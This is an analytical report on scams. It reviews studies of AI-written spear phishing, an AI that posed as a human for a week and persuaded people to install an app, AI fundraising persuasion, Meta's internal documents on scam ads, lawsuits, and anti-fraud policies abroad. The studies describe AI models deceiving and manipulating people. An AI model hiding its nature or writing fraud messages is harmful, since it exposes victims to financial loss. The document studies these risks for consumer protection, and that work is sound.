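In late 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people from university communities who were expecting marketing emails (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*). In the control group, which received a reworked spam message, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails AI wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails a person had checked.

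Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI performed as well as the experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between the two has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. AI also tailored each email to its recipient, using information it had found online, while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the emails. The jump from 12% to 54% probably came more from making a relevant offer than from using AI, since the experts achieved it too.

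*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues), published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same click rates. The results are older than the publication date, because the model that wrote the emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is from 2024.

A much larger trial found a smaller benefit from AI. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Some employees got a generic email, written by either a person or AI. Others got an email that AI tailored to them using public web pages, and 100 got one that a researcher tailored by hand in about seven minutes.

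| Email | Clicks, people with information online | Clicks, people without | Clicks, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 24.2% | none sent | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 10.4% | none sent | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by AI | about 7% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | about 5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

(The published rate for the AI-tailored emails is 10.0%, which is a share of emails sent. The table uses emails delivered, as the published rates for the other groups do.)

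AI made little difference to the generic emails. Among people with information about them online, AI-tailored emails drew between one and a half and two times as many clicks as generic ones, though this estimate is uncertain because only about 300 of these people received each generic email. Czybik and colleagues report that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but that comparison isn't quite fair because only people with information online could get a tailored email, and most of the generic emails went to people without any.

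The researcher's emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI's, though both used the same kind of information. With 99 emails delivered, the researcher's true click rate could be from about 16% to 33%, but even 16% is well above the AI's 10%. The team ran small AI models on its own hardware, assuming that a careful criminal would avoid commercial services. When the team tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles, so a scammer with a stronger model could probably get a click rate above 10%.

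AI also did worse than people in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by Heiding and others with 112 participants. According to Czybik and colleagues, the highest click rate was 44% for emails written by GPT-4 and 79% for emails written by people.

Giving AI more information about someone didn't always help. In the German trial, the people with the most information online were about half as likely to click on a tailored email as everyone else. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) suggest one possible reason. They asked 180 US workers to rate AI-written phishing emails containing up to four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew that every email was fake. Because none of the emails came from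 a human writer, the study tested the effect of personal detail but not whether AI writes better phishing emails than people do.

In 2025, Reuters worked with Heiding to test chatbot-written phishing emails on older people. Reporters first checked whether major chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at the elderly (Carrier Management, 2025). They then picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to fool someone and tried them on 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked, according to MediaPost. The test shows that chatbots can write emails that some older people will fall for, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't establish that chatbots are better at this than scammers already were.

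### A week of text messages

Investment and romance scams cost victims far more than phishing does, and they often depend on long conversations.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues imitated the trust-building part of such a scam. They asked 22 people to text with two strangers every day for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. A few wondered whether it was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was a person.

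The experiment is small, and the comparison favoured the AI in some ways. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. Participants also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas the target of a real scam can stop replying at any time. They were asked only to install a free app, which people will do for someone they would never send money to.

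Even so, this is the only one of these experiments that resembles a romance scam, and the AI kept a conversation going for a week. It made some glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, but people readily accepted its excuses. When they did suspect an AI, it was usually because it seemed to know so much. The experiment used models from early 2025 or before, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how well current models would do.

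### Raising money for a real charity

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people to give money comes from an experiment with an honest charity appeal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text chat. People who chatted with a professional fundraiser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than people who chatted about something unrelated. People who chatted with an AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the fundraisers' effect. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than those in the phishing and romance experiments.

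Most of the AI's advantage came from larger donations. The AI raised the share of people who donated by only 6 percentage points more than the fundraisers did, while its donors gave about 13 pence more each.

This is only indirect evidence about fraud. The charity was real, the money was a bonus participants had just received, and they had signed up for a paid study. A scam victim gives up their own savings, sometimes over many payments, and a bank or relative may be urging them to stop. A scammer also has to keep a false story going. When participants made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, the AI's effect on giving had disappeared. That would matter in a scam that depends on repeated payments, but not in one that seeks a single quick payment.

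In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI posing as a romantic partner would lose this advantage because it has to text like a person, but an AI that openly serves as the help desk of a fake investment site would keep it.

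Matching elite debaters is still impressive, because they moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with less than 5 for ordinary people. Scam operations mostly rely on ordinary people working from scripts. The AI in the week-long experiment also wrote short, delayed messages and still did better than its human rivals, perhaps because it was more attentive or just because the rivals weren't very good.

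Participants in the opinion experiments could barely tell true claims from false ones, a result that applies more directly to fraud. Whether they felt a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

### Cheaper scams

The evidence that AI makes scams cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more persuasive. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write a tailored email by hand, while their AI system did the same for about four cents. In the German trial, tailoring an email with AI cost less than three cents.

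The cost of each email can matter more than its click rate, as a rough calculation shows. Heiding and colleagues use the average Russian wage, $5.47 an hour, in their cost estimates. At that wage, $100 would pay for about 157 of the emails that took the German trial's researcher seven minutes each, and at the trial's click rates those would produce about 38 clicks. The same $100 would pay for more than 3,300 AI-tailored emails, which would produce about 330 clicks. The AI emails got less than half as many clicks per email, but they would get almost nine times as many for the same money, provided the scammer could find enough people to target.

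AI saves scammers money only on tailored messages. A generic email costs almost nothing per recipient whoever writes it, because a scammer can send the same text to everyone. AI had made tailoring affordable by 2023, but not cheaper than the older method. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* estimated that year that a traditional phishing attack cost $0.25 and a fully automated, tailored one cost $0.34.

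The large compounds in Southeast Asia that run many romance and investment scams have different costs because they use forced labour. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, mostly scripted text work that AI could take over. But insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than AI replacements. Falling AI prices or more police raids could change that.

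The compounds used AI to help their workers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate or polish messages or to draft replies. This let workers approach victims in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. The interviews are the best evidence here that AI lets scammers reach more people, but they rely on insiders' own accounts, and nobody measured how much extra money AI brought in.

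In his Senate testimony, Winters cited a Boston Consulting Group forecast that AI will cut the cost of running a scam by 90% or more over the next few years. The experiments support savings of that size for researching targets and writing emails. They don't cover the cost of laundering money, buying stolen identities or running fake investment sites.

### Do the usual tips still work?

Winters has also said that the common tips for spotting a scam are out of date. He wrote in his testimony that AI-generated text no longer sets off the "alarm bells we've trained people to look for", such as spelling mistakes and odd grammar. The experiments mostly support him on flaws in the message itself, but they give less reason to drop advice about suspicious senders and requests.

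Consumer groups still publish tips of both kinds. The National Council on Aging's guide, *What Are AI Scams?*, lists unnatural language as a warning sign, along with unexpected requests for personal information. *How to spot and avoid AI scams*, from the British consumer group Which?, tells people to listen for strange background noises or robotic voices in fake videos.

Unnatural language is now a poor clue that an email is a scam. Participants in the 2024 phishing experiment found the wording and layout of the AI emails as trustworthy as those of the email written by experts.

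AI copies of voices are also hard to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied 220 people's voices with AI and played short clips to 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the speaker was the same. When one clip was real and the other was a copy of the same voice, they thought it was the same speaker about 80% of the time. The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the copies and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

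Many listeners said they had listened to background noise, but Barrington and colleagues found no sign that this helped. Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so the team suggests keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. That advice may already be dated, since the cloning tool was from 2024. The listeners also knew that some voices might be fake, or at least were concentrating on who was speaking, and a frightened grandparent may not be able to concentrate on that. The experiment didn't include human impersonators, so it can't show whether scammers take more money with a cloned voice than by claiming to be a grandson on a bad line.

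Clues outside the text have remained more useful. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion in Heiding and colleagues' experiment. The workers in Francia and colleagues' survey noticed details that didn't match their jobs and requests that came through the wrong channel. Better writing won't remove these clues, although better research by AI might remove some. None of these experiments tested Winters's alternative advice to pause before paying and to hang up.

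The evidence on training and warnings is mixed. In the German trial, every employee got a warning and links to training material at least a week before the emails arrived, and about 10% still clicked on the AI-tailored ones. The trial had no unwarned group, so it can't show how many more people would have clicked without the warning. Czybik and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who got no warning clicked more often, as well as three studies in which training worked and three in which it had little effect.

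The click rate on generic emails at the university fell from 5–7% in 2024 to about 4% in the trial. Training may have helped, but staff holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, recommends adding personalised attacks to training.

Winters argues that individual vigilance is no longer enough to protect people, and the German trial fits that view. Even if nine in ten people ignore a tailored email, a scammer who sends thousands of them, at a few dollars per hundred, will get hundreds of clicks.

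Software could do some of the work of spotting scams, but its results vary widely. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails from the trial. In a separate test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would flag legitimate mail. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used content filters on 250 simulated romance scam conversations, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. The filters look for abusive or openly criminal messages, but the messages in the early weeks of a romance scam are friendly.

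### Why clicks don't convert into dollars

A click usually costs the victim nothing by itself. To estimate a scammer's income, Heiding and colleagues multiplied three numbers:

expected income per email = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payment × average payment

They measured only the chance of a click. They used an industry estimate of $136 for the average payment. They found no credible figure for the chance that a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. With a click rate of 54%, 1,000 emails would bring in about $440 at the lowest rate and $5,800 at the highest. Their finding that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on these borrowed numbers, and they note that it excludes the time needed to turn a click into money.

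The chance that a click leads to a payment could also differ between AI and human messages. A very convincing email may attract clicks from cautious people who then stop when a website asks for their bank details. In that case, doubling the clicks would less than double the losses.

Scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues that once a victim trusts the scammer, senior staff take over and ask for the money. If AI produces more trusting victims than those staff can handle, some of the extra trust won't lead to extra losses. AI scams may also replace scams that people would have run anyway, and victims who have already lost their savings to one scam can't lose the same money to another.

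But AI could also increase losses without changing click rates. If AI is as convincing as a human scammer but lets the same group contact ten times as many people, an experiment comparing click rates will find no effect, even though the group's victims could lose several times as much in total.

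## Documents and lawsuits about the platforms that carry scams

CFA argues that social media companies let scams spread, earn money from the ones that are paid advertisements, and so do less to stop them than they could. Most of its evidence concerns Meta, the company it is suing. That evidence is strong on what Meta's staff knew and on the company's financial reasons to move slowly, but much weaker on how much money victims would have kept if Meta had been stricter.

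### Which platforms victims name

In July the Consumer Federation of America listed Facebook (57%), Instagram (22%) and WhatsApp (8%), all owned by Meta, as the top three online platforms associated with scams. The percentages come from the Better Business Bureau's report for 2024. The bureau asked victims which platforms had been involved and let them select all that applied. The Consumer Federation of America explained this in March but not in July.

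The 57% is the share of victims who named Facebook, which may be quite different from Facebook's share of the money lost. Someone who lost $40 on fake shoes counts as much as someone who lost $400,000 on fake cryptocurrency. The three figures also can't be added together, because a scam that began on Facebook and moved to WhatsApp would count for both. And a platform with a huge audience will get many mentions even if its users are no more likely than anyone else to encounter a scammer.

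CFA's July press release also cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance finding that 81% of US scam attempts happened on platforms with a direct message function, a category that includes many services besides social media. In the same survey, social media was a contact channel in only 32% of attempts, and the services people most often associated with scams included Google's Gmail as well as Facebook and Instagram.

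The Federal Trade Commission's figures are better evidence because they measure losses in dollars. The Consumer Federation of America quotes the FTC as saying that people reported losing more money in 2025 to scams that began on social media than to those that began in any other way. They reported losing far more on Facebook alone than through text messages or email. Reported losses from social media scams were eight times as high as in 2020, while all losses reported to the FTC grew a little more than fivefold, so social media's share rose by about half.

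In 2024, people aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $561 million to scams that began on social media. This was more than through any other channel, but only 23% of the $2.4 billion they reported losing in total. The true share could be higher because some reports don't identify a contact method. Some of these scams may have started with free posts or private messages, and Meta earns advertising revenue directly only from paid ads.

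### What Meta's internal documents contain

On November 6, 2025, Reuters described internal documents from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints that article and the later ones in the series, which won a Pulitzer. The table lists the main findings with responses from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone.

| In the documents | Meta's answer |
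|---|---|
| Ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of revenue for 2024, about $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads. The true figure was lower, but Stone declined to give it |
| Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and charged other likely scammers more | The higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly |
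| In early 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Leaders decided to vet advertisers more strictly only when regulators were about to act | This is not company policy |

The $16 billion covers illegal casinos, sexual services and banned medical products as well as scams. A narrower estimate in the documents covers only "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta's platforms showed 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, roughly 4% of the company's revenue. Scammers presumably take more from victims than they spend on advertising, so if most of these ads were scams, they probably cost victims more than $7 billion a year. That figure is worldwide, so it can't be compared directly with CFA's $148.2 billion for the United States.

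A 95% threshold protects honest businesses from a mistaken ban, but it also lets an advertiser that Meta's software rates as 90% likely to be a fraudster keep buying ads at a higher price. Meta sells ads by auction, so these "penalty bids" make it harder for a suspect to win. In its complaint, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) argues that the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes. That may be true of each ad sold. Meta hasn't published the tests, but if Stone is right that overall revenue fell, the company didn't profit from the policy as a whole.

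The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million in the first half of 2025, including revenue from harmless ads blocked by mistake. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the high-risk scam ads. Yet executives also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction nearly 20 times as large as the limit. The limit and the planned cut may be compatible, because the limit applied to one team and Meta can sell a blocked ad's space to another advertiser.

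The clearest evidence about incentives comes from Meta's own staff. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that the $3.5 billion it earned every six months from the riskiest of these ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders kept their accounts after more than 500 strikes.

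Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said Meta had made the 10.1% estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and then went ahead with that spending. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had so far removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. He also said that Meta, its users and legitimate advertisers do not want such ads.

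The 134 million removals show that Meta was acting against scams, but not how much it missed. The fall in user reports is more informative, though people may have given up on reporting scams. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of scammers messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

### Later disclosures

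In December 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's advertising sales in China. The government bans Meta's platforms there, but Chinese companies can buy ads aimed at foreigners. Meta calculated that about 19% of its $18 billion in Chinese sales in 2024 came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Then, according to one document, the team was asked to pause its work because of a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

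Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. He said Zuckerberg hadn't ordered it closed, but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He also said Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months. Even so, the episode is the best evidence in the documents that Meta could have removed many more banned ads than it did.

A second set of documents concerned checks on advertisers' identities, which CFA wants for everyone who buys ads. Staff estimated that checking all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%. They also estimated that the company could start in any country within six weeks. Meta chose to check them all only where the law required it. It also looked for ways to make scam ads harder for regulators to find. In Japan, employees repeated the searches that officials were likely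 to run in Meta's public ad library, then deleted the scams they found. Stone replied that deleting those ads also removed them from the platforms, that verification is "not a silver bullet", and that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified.

The series also provides evidence about AI that complaints to the FBI can't. One of the reporters, Jeff Horwitz, bought Facebook and Instagram ads that asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, an absurd return. Meta's software offered AI-generated variants, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz declined them and ran the originals, which reached more than 20,000 users and drew over three dozen inquiries. A single test can't show how often real scammers accept such help or whether the new wording would have worked better.

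### How many losses could Meta have prevented?

Consumer Reports (2025), another consumer group, cited the documents in a letter to the FTC and state attorneys general. It argued that Meta knew how large the problem was and refused to take basic steps, but that the company should not be strictly liable for everything illegal on its platforms. The documents support the claim about Meta's knowledge well, since they show that its staff measured the scam ads, worked out what removing them would cost, and compared that with the likely fines.

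The documents contain much less about losses. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. The Virgin Islands government changed "involved in" to "responsible for" when it sued Meta, but "involved in" is broader. For example, a romance scammer might find a victim on Facebook, talk to her on WhatsApp and take her money through a cryptocurrency exchange. Without Facebook, the scammer might have used another site.

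The documents allow a rough estimate of how many scams identity checks would prevent. Meta's tests found that scam ads fell by as much as 29% in places that already require the checks. If that third of successful American scams all began with paid ads, and 29% fewer scam ads meant 29% fewer of those scams, identity checks would prevent about 10% of successful scams in the country.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because many scams on Meta's platforms don't involve ads. In late 2024, Meta estimated that users were exposed to 22 billion scam attempts a day through fake profiles, free listings and other unpaid content, on top of the 15 billion ads. If the ads and the unpaid attempts succeeded equally often, the 10% would fall to about 4%. Neither figure is a forecast, since an ad for a fake investment can cost a victim far more than a fake listing, and enforcement could go well beyond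 identity checks. The team working on China halved the share of banned ads there, but nobody measured the effect on victims' losses.

When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in one market, its software showed their ads more often in others, and staff noted that the harm would move there too. Consultants hired by Meta also found that some Chinese advertisers use AI to forge documents in case the company asks for identification.

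### Three lawsuits against Meta

CFA, Santa Clara County in California and the US Virgin Islands all accuse Meta of breaking consumer protection laws.

| | CFA | Santa Clara County | US Virgin Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | April 2026 | May 2026 | December 2025 |
| Court | D.C. Superior Court | Santa Clara County Superior Court | Superior Court of the Virgin Islands |
| Law | D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act | California false-advertising and unfair-business-practices laws | Two territorial laws on consumer protection and fraud |
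| Seeks | Damages, illegal profits, an injunction | Restitution, civil damages, an injunction | Civil penalties, improper profits, an injunction |

CFA sued Meta on behalf of itself and a proposed class of Facebook users in the District of Columbia. It claims that Meta deceived them by playing down the scams on its platforms and exaggerating its efforts to stop them. According to Lennett (2026), *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*, the complaint puts losses to scams that began on social media at $2.7 billion or more between 2021 and 2023. That figure covers all social media companies, not just Meta.

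BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a law firm's account of the California case, reports that the county accuses Meta of charging likely scammers a premium and of using AI tools that target vulnerable people. The page puts Meta's "violating revenue" at $7 billion a year. Reuters used that term for income from all ads that break Meta's rules, which was projected at $16 billion, and its $7 billion figure covered only high-risk scam ads. The laws in the table come from United States Real Estate Investor's *United States Meta Wins Real Estate Scam Ad Battle* (2026), a blog post whose title appears to refer to a different case.

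The Virgin Islands suit is broader because it also accuses Meta of harming children. In *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice calls the suit the first attempt by an attorney general to address fraud on Meta's platforms. The department applies the 10% projection to 2025, while Reuters applied it to 2024. Meta told Reuters that it strongly disagrees with the allegations.

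### Immunity for other people's content

Meta's main defence in this kind of case is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Meta argues that it isn't liable for scam ads because they come from the scammers. The law professor Eric Goldman said in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* that Section 230 could block claims under state law such as Santa Clara's, though it doesn't apply to federal prosecutions.

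Plaintiffs have tried several ways around it, with mixed results:

- **Meta's promises.** In *Calise*, a case brought by Facebook users, a federal appeals court threw out claims of negligence and unfair competition but revived the claims for breach of contract, Courthouse News reported. The trial judge later found that Meta had made "unambiguous and well-defined promises" to act against harmful content, according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*.
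- **Meta's AI.** In *Bouck*, investors who lost money on Chinese penny stocks alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped write the scam ads. A judge rejected the Section 230 defence in March 2026, but dismissed the case in June because federal securities law barred it, as Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, recounts.
- **Meta's algorithms.** In *Suddeth*, which concerned similar ads, the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's software had spread them, and the court accepted the Section 230 defence. At a hearing in August on a later attempt by two impersonated financial professionals, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

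*Calise* is back before the appeals court. Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which CFA and other groups joined, supports the users. Meta answered in September that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

CFA's own case relies on Meta's statements about itself, which is probably CFA's best way around Section 230. Meta's *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on June 15, argues that the court has no jurisdiction and that CFA hasn't stated a valid claim. Meta also relies on its terms of service, which don't guarantee that its products will always be safe, according to *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit* (Winters, 2026). The dispute is partly over whether that disclaimer cancels out Meta's more reassuring public statements. In July, CFA replied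 that Section 230 doesn't give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

Two decisions in other cases offer CFA some encouragement. In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, another D.C. Superior Court judge refused to dismiss a suit against Meta under the same consumer law. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false public statements about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Neither case was about scams, and neither ruling binds the judge in CFA's case.

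A win for CFA wouldn't establish how much of the $148.2 billion is due to Meta. A court can find that a company misled its users without deciding how many of them lost money as a result.

### Bills in Congress and New York

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, introduced the Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct (SCAM) Act in February 2026, according to Payments Dive. House members have also introduced the bill, which would require platforms to verify advertisers and act against fraudulent content. New York's Fraudulent Social Media Advertising Prevention Act would go further by requiring platforms to screen ads for fraud before publishing them. Senator Mark Kelly's Senior Chatbot Protection Act would require companies to disclose clearly when a customer is dealing with AI and strengthen protections for older people.

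All three were still proposals when the Consumer Federation of America described them in July. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the new terms of Congress and the New York legislature start in January 2027. CFA published its own model bill, the SAFE Platforms Act, in September.

Meta's documents suggest that a national rule would protect people in Wisconsin better than a law in New York alone. If scam ads moved between states as they did between countries, blocking them in New York could send more of them to Wisconsin. Verifying advertisers isn't enough by itself, because in one market that Meta studied, verified advertisers still produced half as much prohibited advertising as unverified ones.

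The disclosure rule in Kelly's bill could help someone who doesn't realise that a company's chatbot is a machine, but it would do little about a criminal who uses AI to pose as a girlfriend or a grandson, because someone already committing fraud is unlikely to obey it.

### The complaint about Speechify

CFA has also accused Speechify, a company that makes AI tools, of facilitating impersonation scams. On July 27, 2026, the day before it released the new loss estimate, CFA asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate the company's voice-cloning practices. The request is not a lawsuit, and the agencies can decide whether to pursue it.

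Scams that impersonate a relative in distress made up about $5 million of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, though some victims may not have recognised a cloned voice. Only some of these scams involved voice cloning.

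## Whether losses fell where rules or policing changed

CFA wants Congress to make companies do more to stop scams. The United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore already have similar measures, so their loss figures are some evidence of what they can achieve. Reported losses in Australia are well below their 2022 peak, and Singapore's have fallen since 2024. Reported losses in the UK have risen, although an evaluation found a decline in the scams that its new refund rule was meant to reduce.

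### Comparing losses before and after a rule

The simplest test is to compare losses before and after a rule takes effect. The difference is the rule's effect only if losses would otherwise have stayed the same, which is a risky assumption when they can rise by 70% in a year. Governments also tend to introduce several measures at once, and scammers can switch to payment methods that a rule doesn't cover or to victims in another country.

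A refund rule also gives victims a new reason to report, so recorded losses could rise even if the rule works. A comparison group that the rule didn't affect would help with most of these problems, but all three countries applied their main measures nationwide.

| | Main change | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mandatory refunds, October 2024 | £460 million | £484 million | £576 million | +25% |
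| Australia | National Anti-Scam Centre, July 2023 | A$2.7 billion | A$2.0 billion | A$2.2 billion | −20% |
| Singapore | Police power to restrict accounts, July 2025 | S$652 million | S$1,112 million | S$913 million | +40% |

Losses reported to IC3 rose by 67% over the same two years. The amounts themselves aren't comparable between countries because each counts different things. Singapore, for example, has about as many people as Wisconsin, but its reported losses for 2025 were more than three times as high.

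### The United Kingdom's refund rule

Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers tricked into sending money to scammers. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. The rule covers domestic transfers by individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. It doesn't cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Banks can refuse to refund customers who were too careless, but they rarely do.

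The two main sources appear to disagree about whether losses then fell. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, shows that losses from payments victims authorised themselves rose by 19% in 2025. But Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that losses in the rule's first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

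Much of the disagreement is about when to count a loss. UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the scam happened. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 were probably for scams that began before the rule. Investment scams account for £63 million of the £92 million increase in UK Finance's total. Without them, losses still rose 9% in 2025 but were only about 1% higher than in 2023.

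If this explanation is right, investment losses in UK Finance's figures should start to fall as the older claims drop out. That would be a useful check, because Frontier Economics can't yet measure scams that take a long time to discover. To compare the two periods fairly, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months. If scammers moved towards slower schemes, its measure would fall even if total losses didn't.

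The best evidence that the rule caused the decline comes from differences between firms. Before the rule, some firms received far more scam money than others, relative to the payments they handled. The five firms with the highest rates then cut them by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. An effective rule would produce this pattern, because the firms with the highest rates had the most to lose from paying half of each refund. But unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own, which could explain part of the difference.

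Losses had also started falling before the rule took effect. In the first half of 2024 they were 18% lower than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. Banks knew by December 2023 that the rule was coming, so they may have improved their checks early, but they could have had other reasons to do so.

Some of the fraud probably moved. Frontier Economics estimates that individuals' losses through international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase would offset more than half of the £73 million fall. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges grew more, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since before the rule, and most of them are already counted in the 21% estimate.

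Changes in reporting are less of a concern here because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and any extra claims it encouraged would make the measured decline smaller than the actual one.

Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was at least partly responsible for the decline, which seems fair. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole decline to the rule. The regulator wrote the rule, so it has a reason to prefer the stronger claim.

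The share of losses that firms refunded to victims rose from 54% to 65%, including losses outside the rule. For losses within it, firms refunded 88%, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Refunds don't recover the money from scammers, and UK Finance uses this point to argue that technology and telecom companies should share the cost, which would also save its members money.

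### Australia's fall came before its new law

Australia opened its National Anti-Scam Centre on July 1, 2023. The centre combines reports from banks, police and the public, and passes suspicious websites, phone numbers and advertisements to companies that can block them. In February 2025, parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework, which will place duties on banks, telecom companies and digital platforms.

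The framework can't have caused the fall in losses, which happened before it became law. According to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), reported losses fell from a peak of A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024. They then rose by 7.8% in 2025. In March 2026 the government still hadn't designated the industries that would have to comply. In *Wrong direction*, the Australian advocacy group Consumer Action complained that the framework was "gathering dust".

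The centre is a more plausible cause, but losses had probably begun to fall before it could have had much effect. They were 13% lower in 2023, when the centre was open for only half the year. Telecom companies had been blocking scam calls since 2020 under an industry code. Losses had also jumped from A$1.8 billion in 2021 to the 2022 peak, so part of the later fall may just be a return to normal after an exceptional year.

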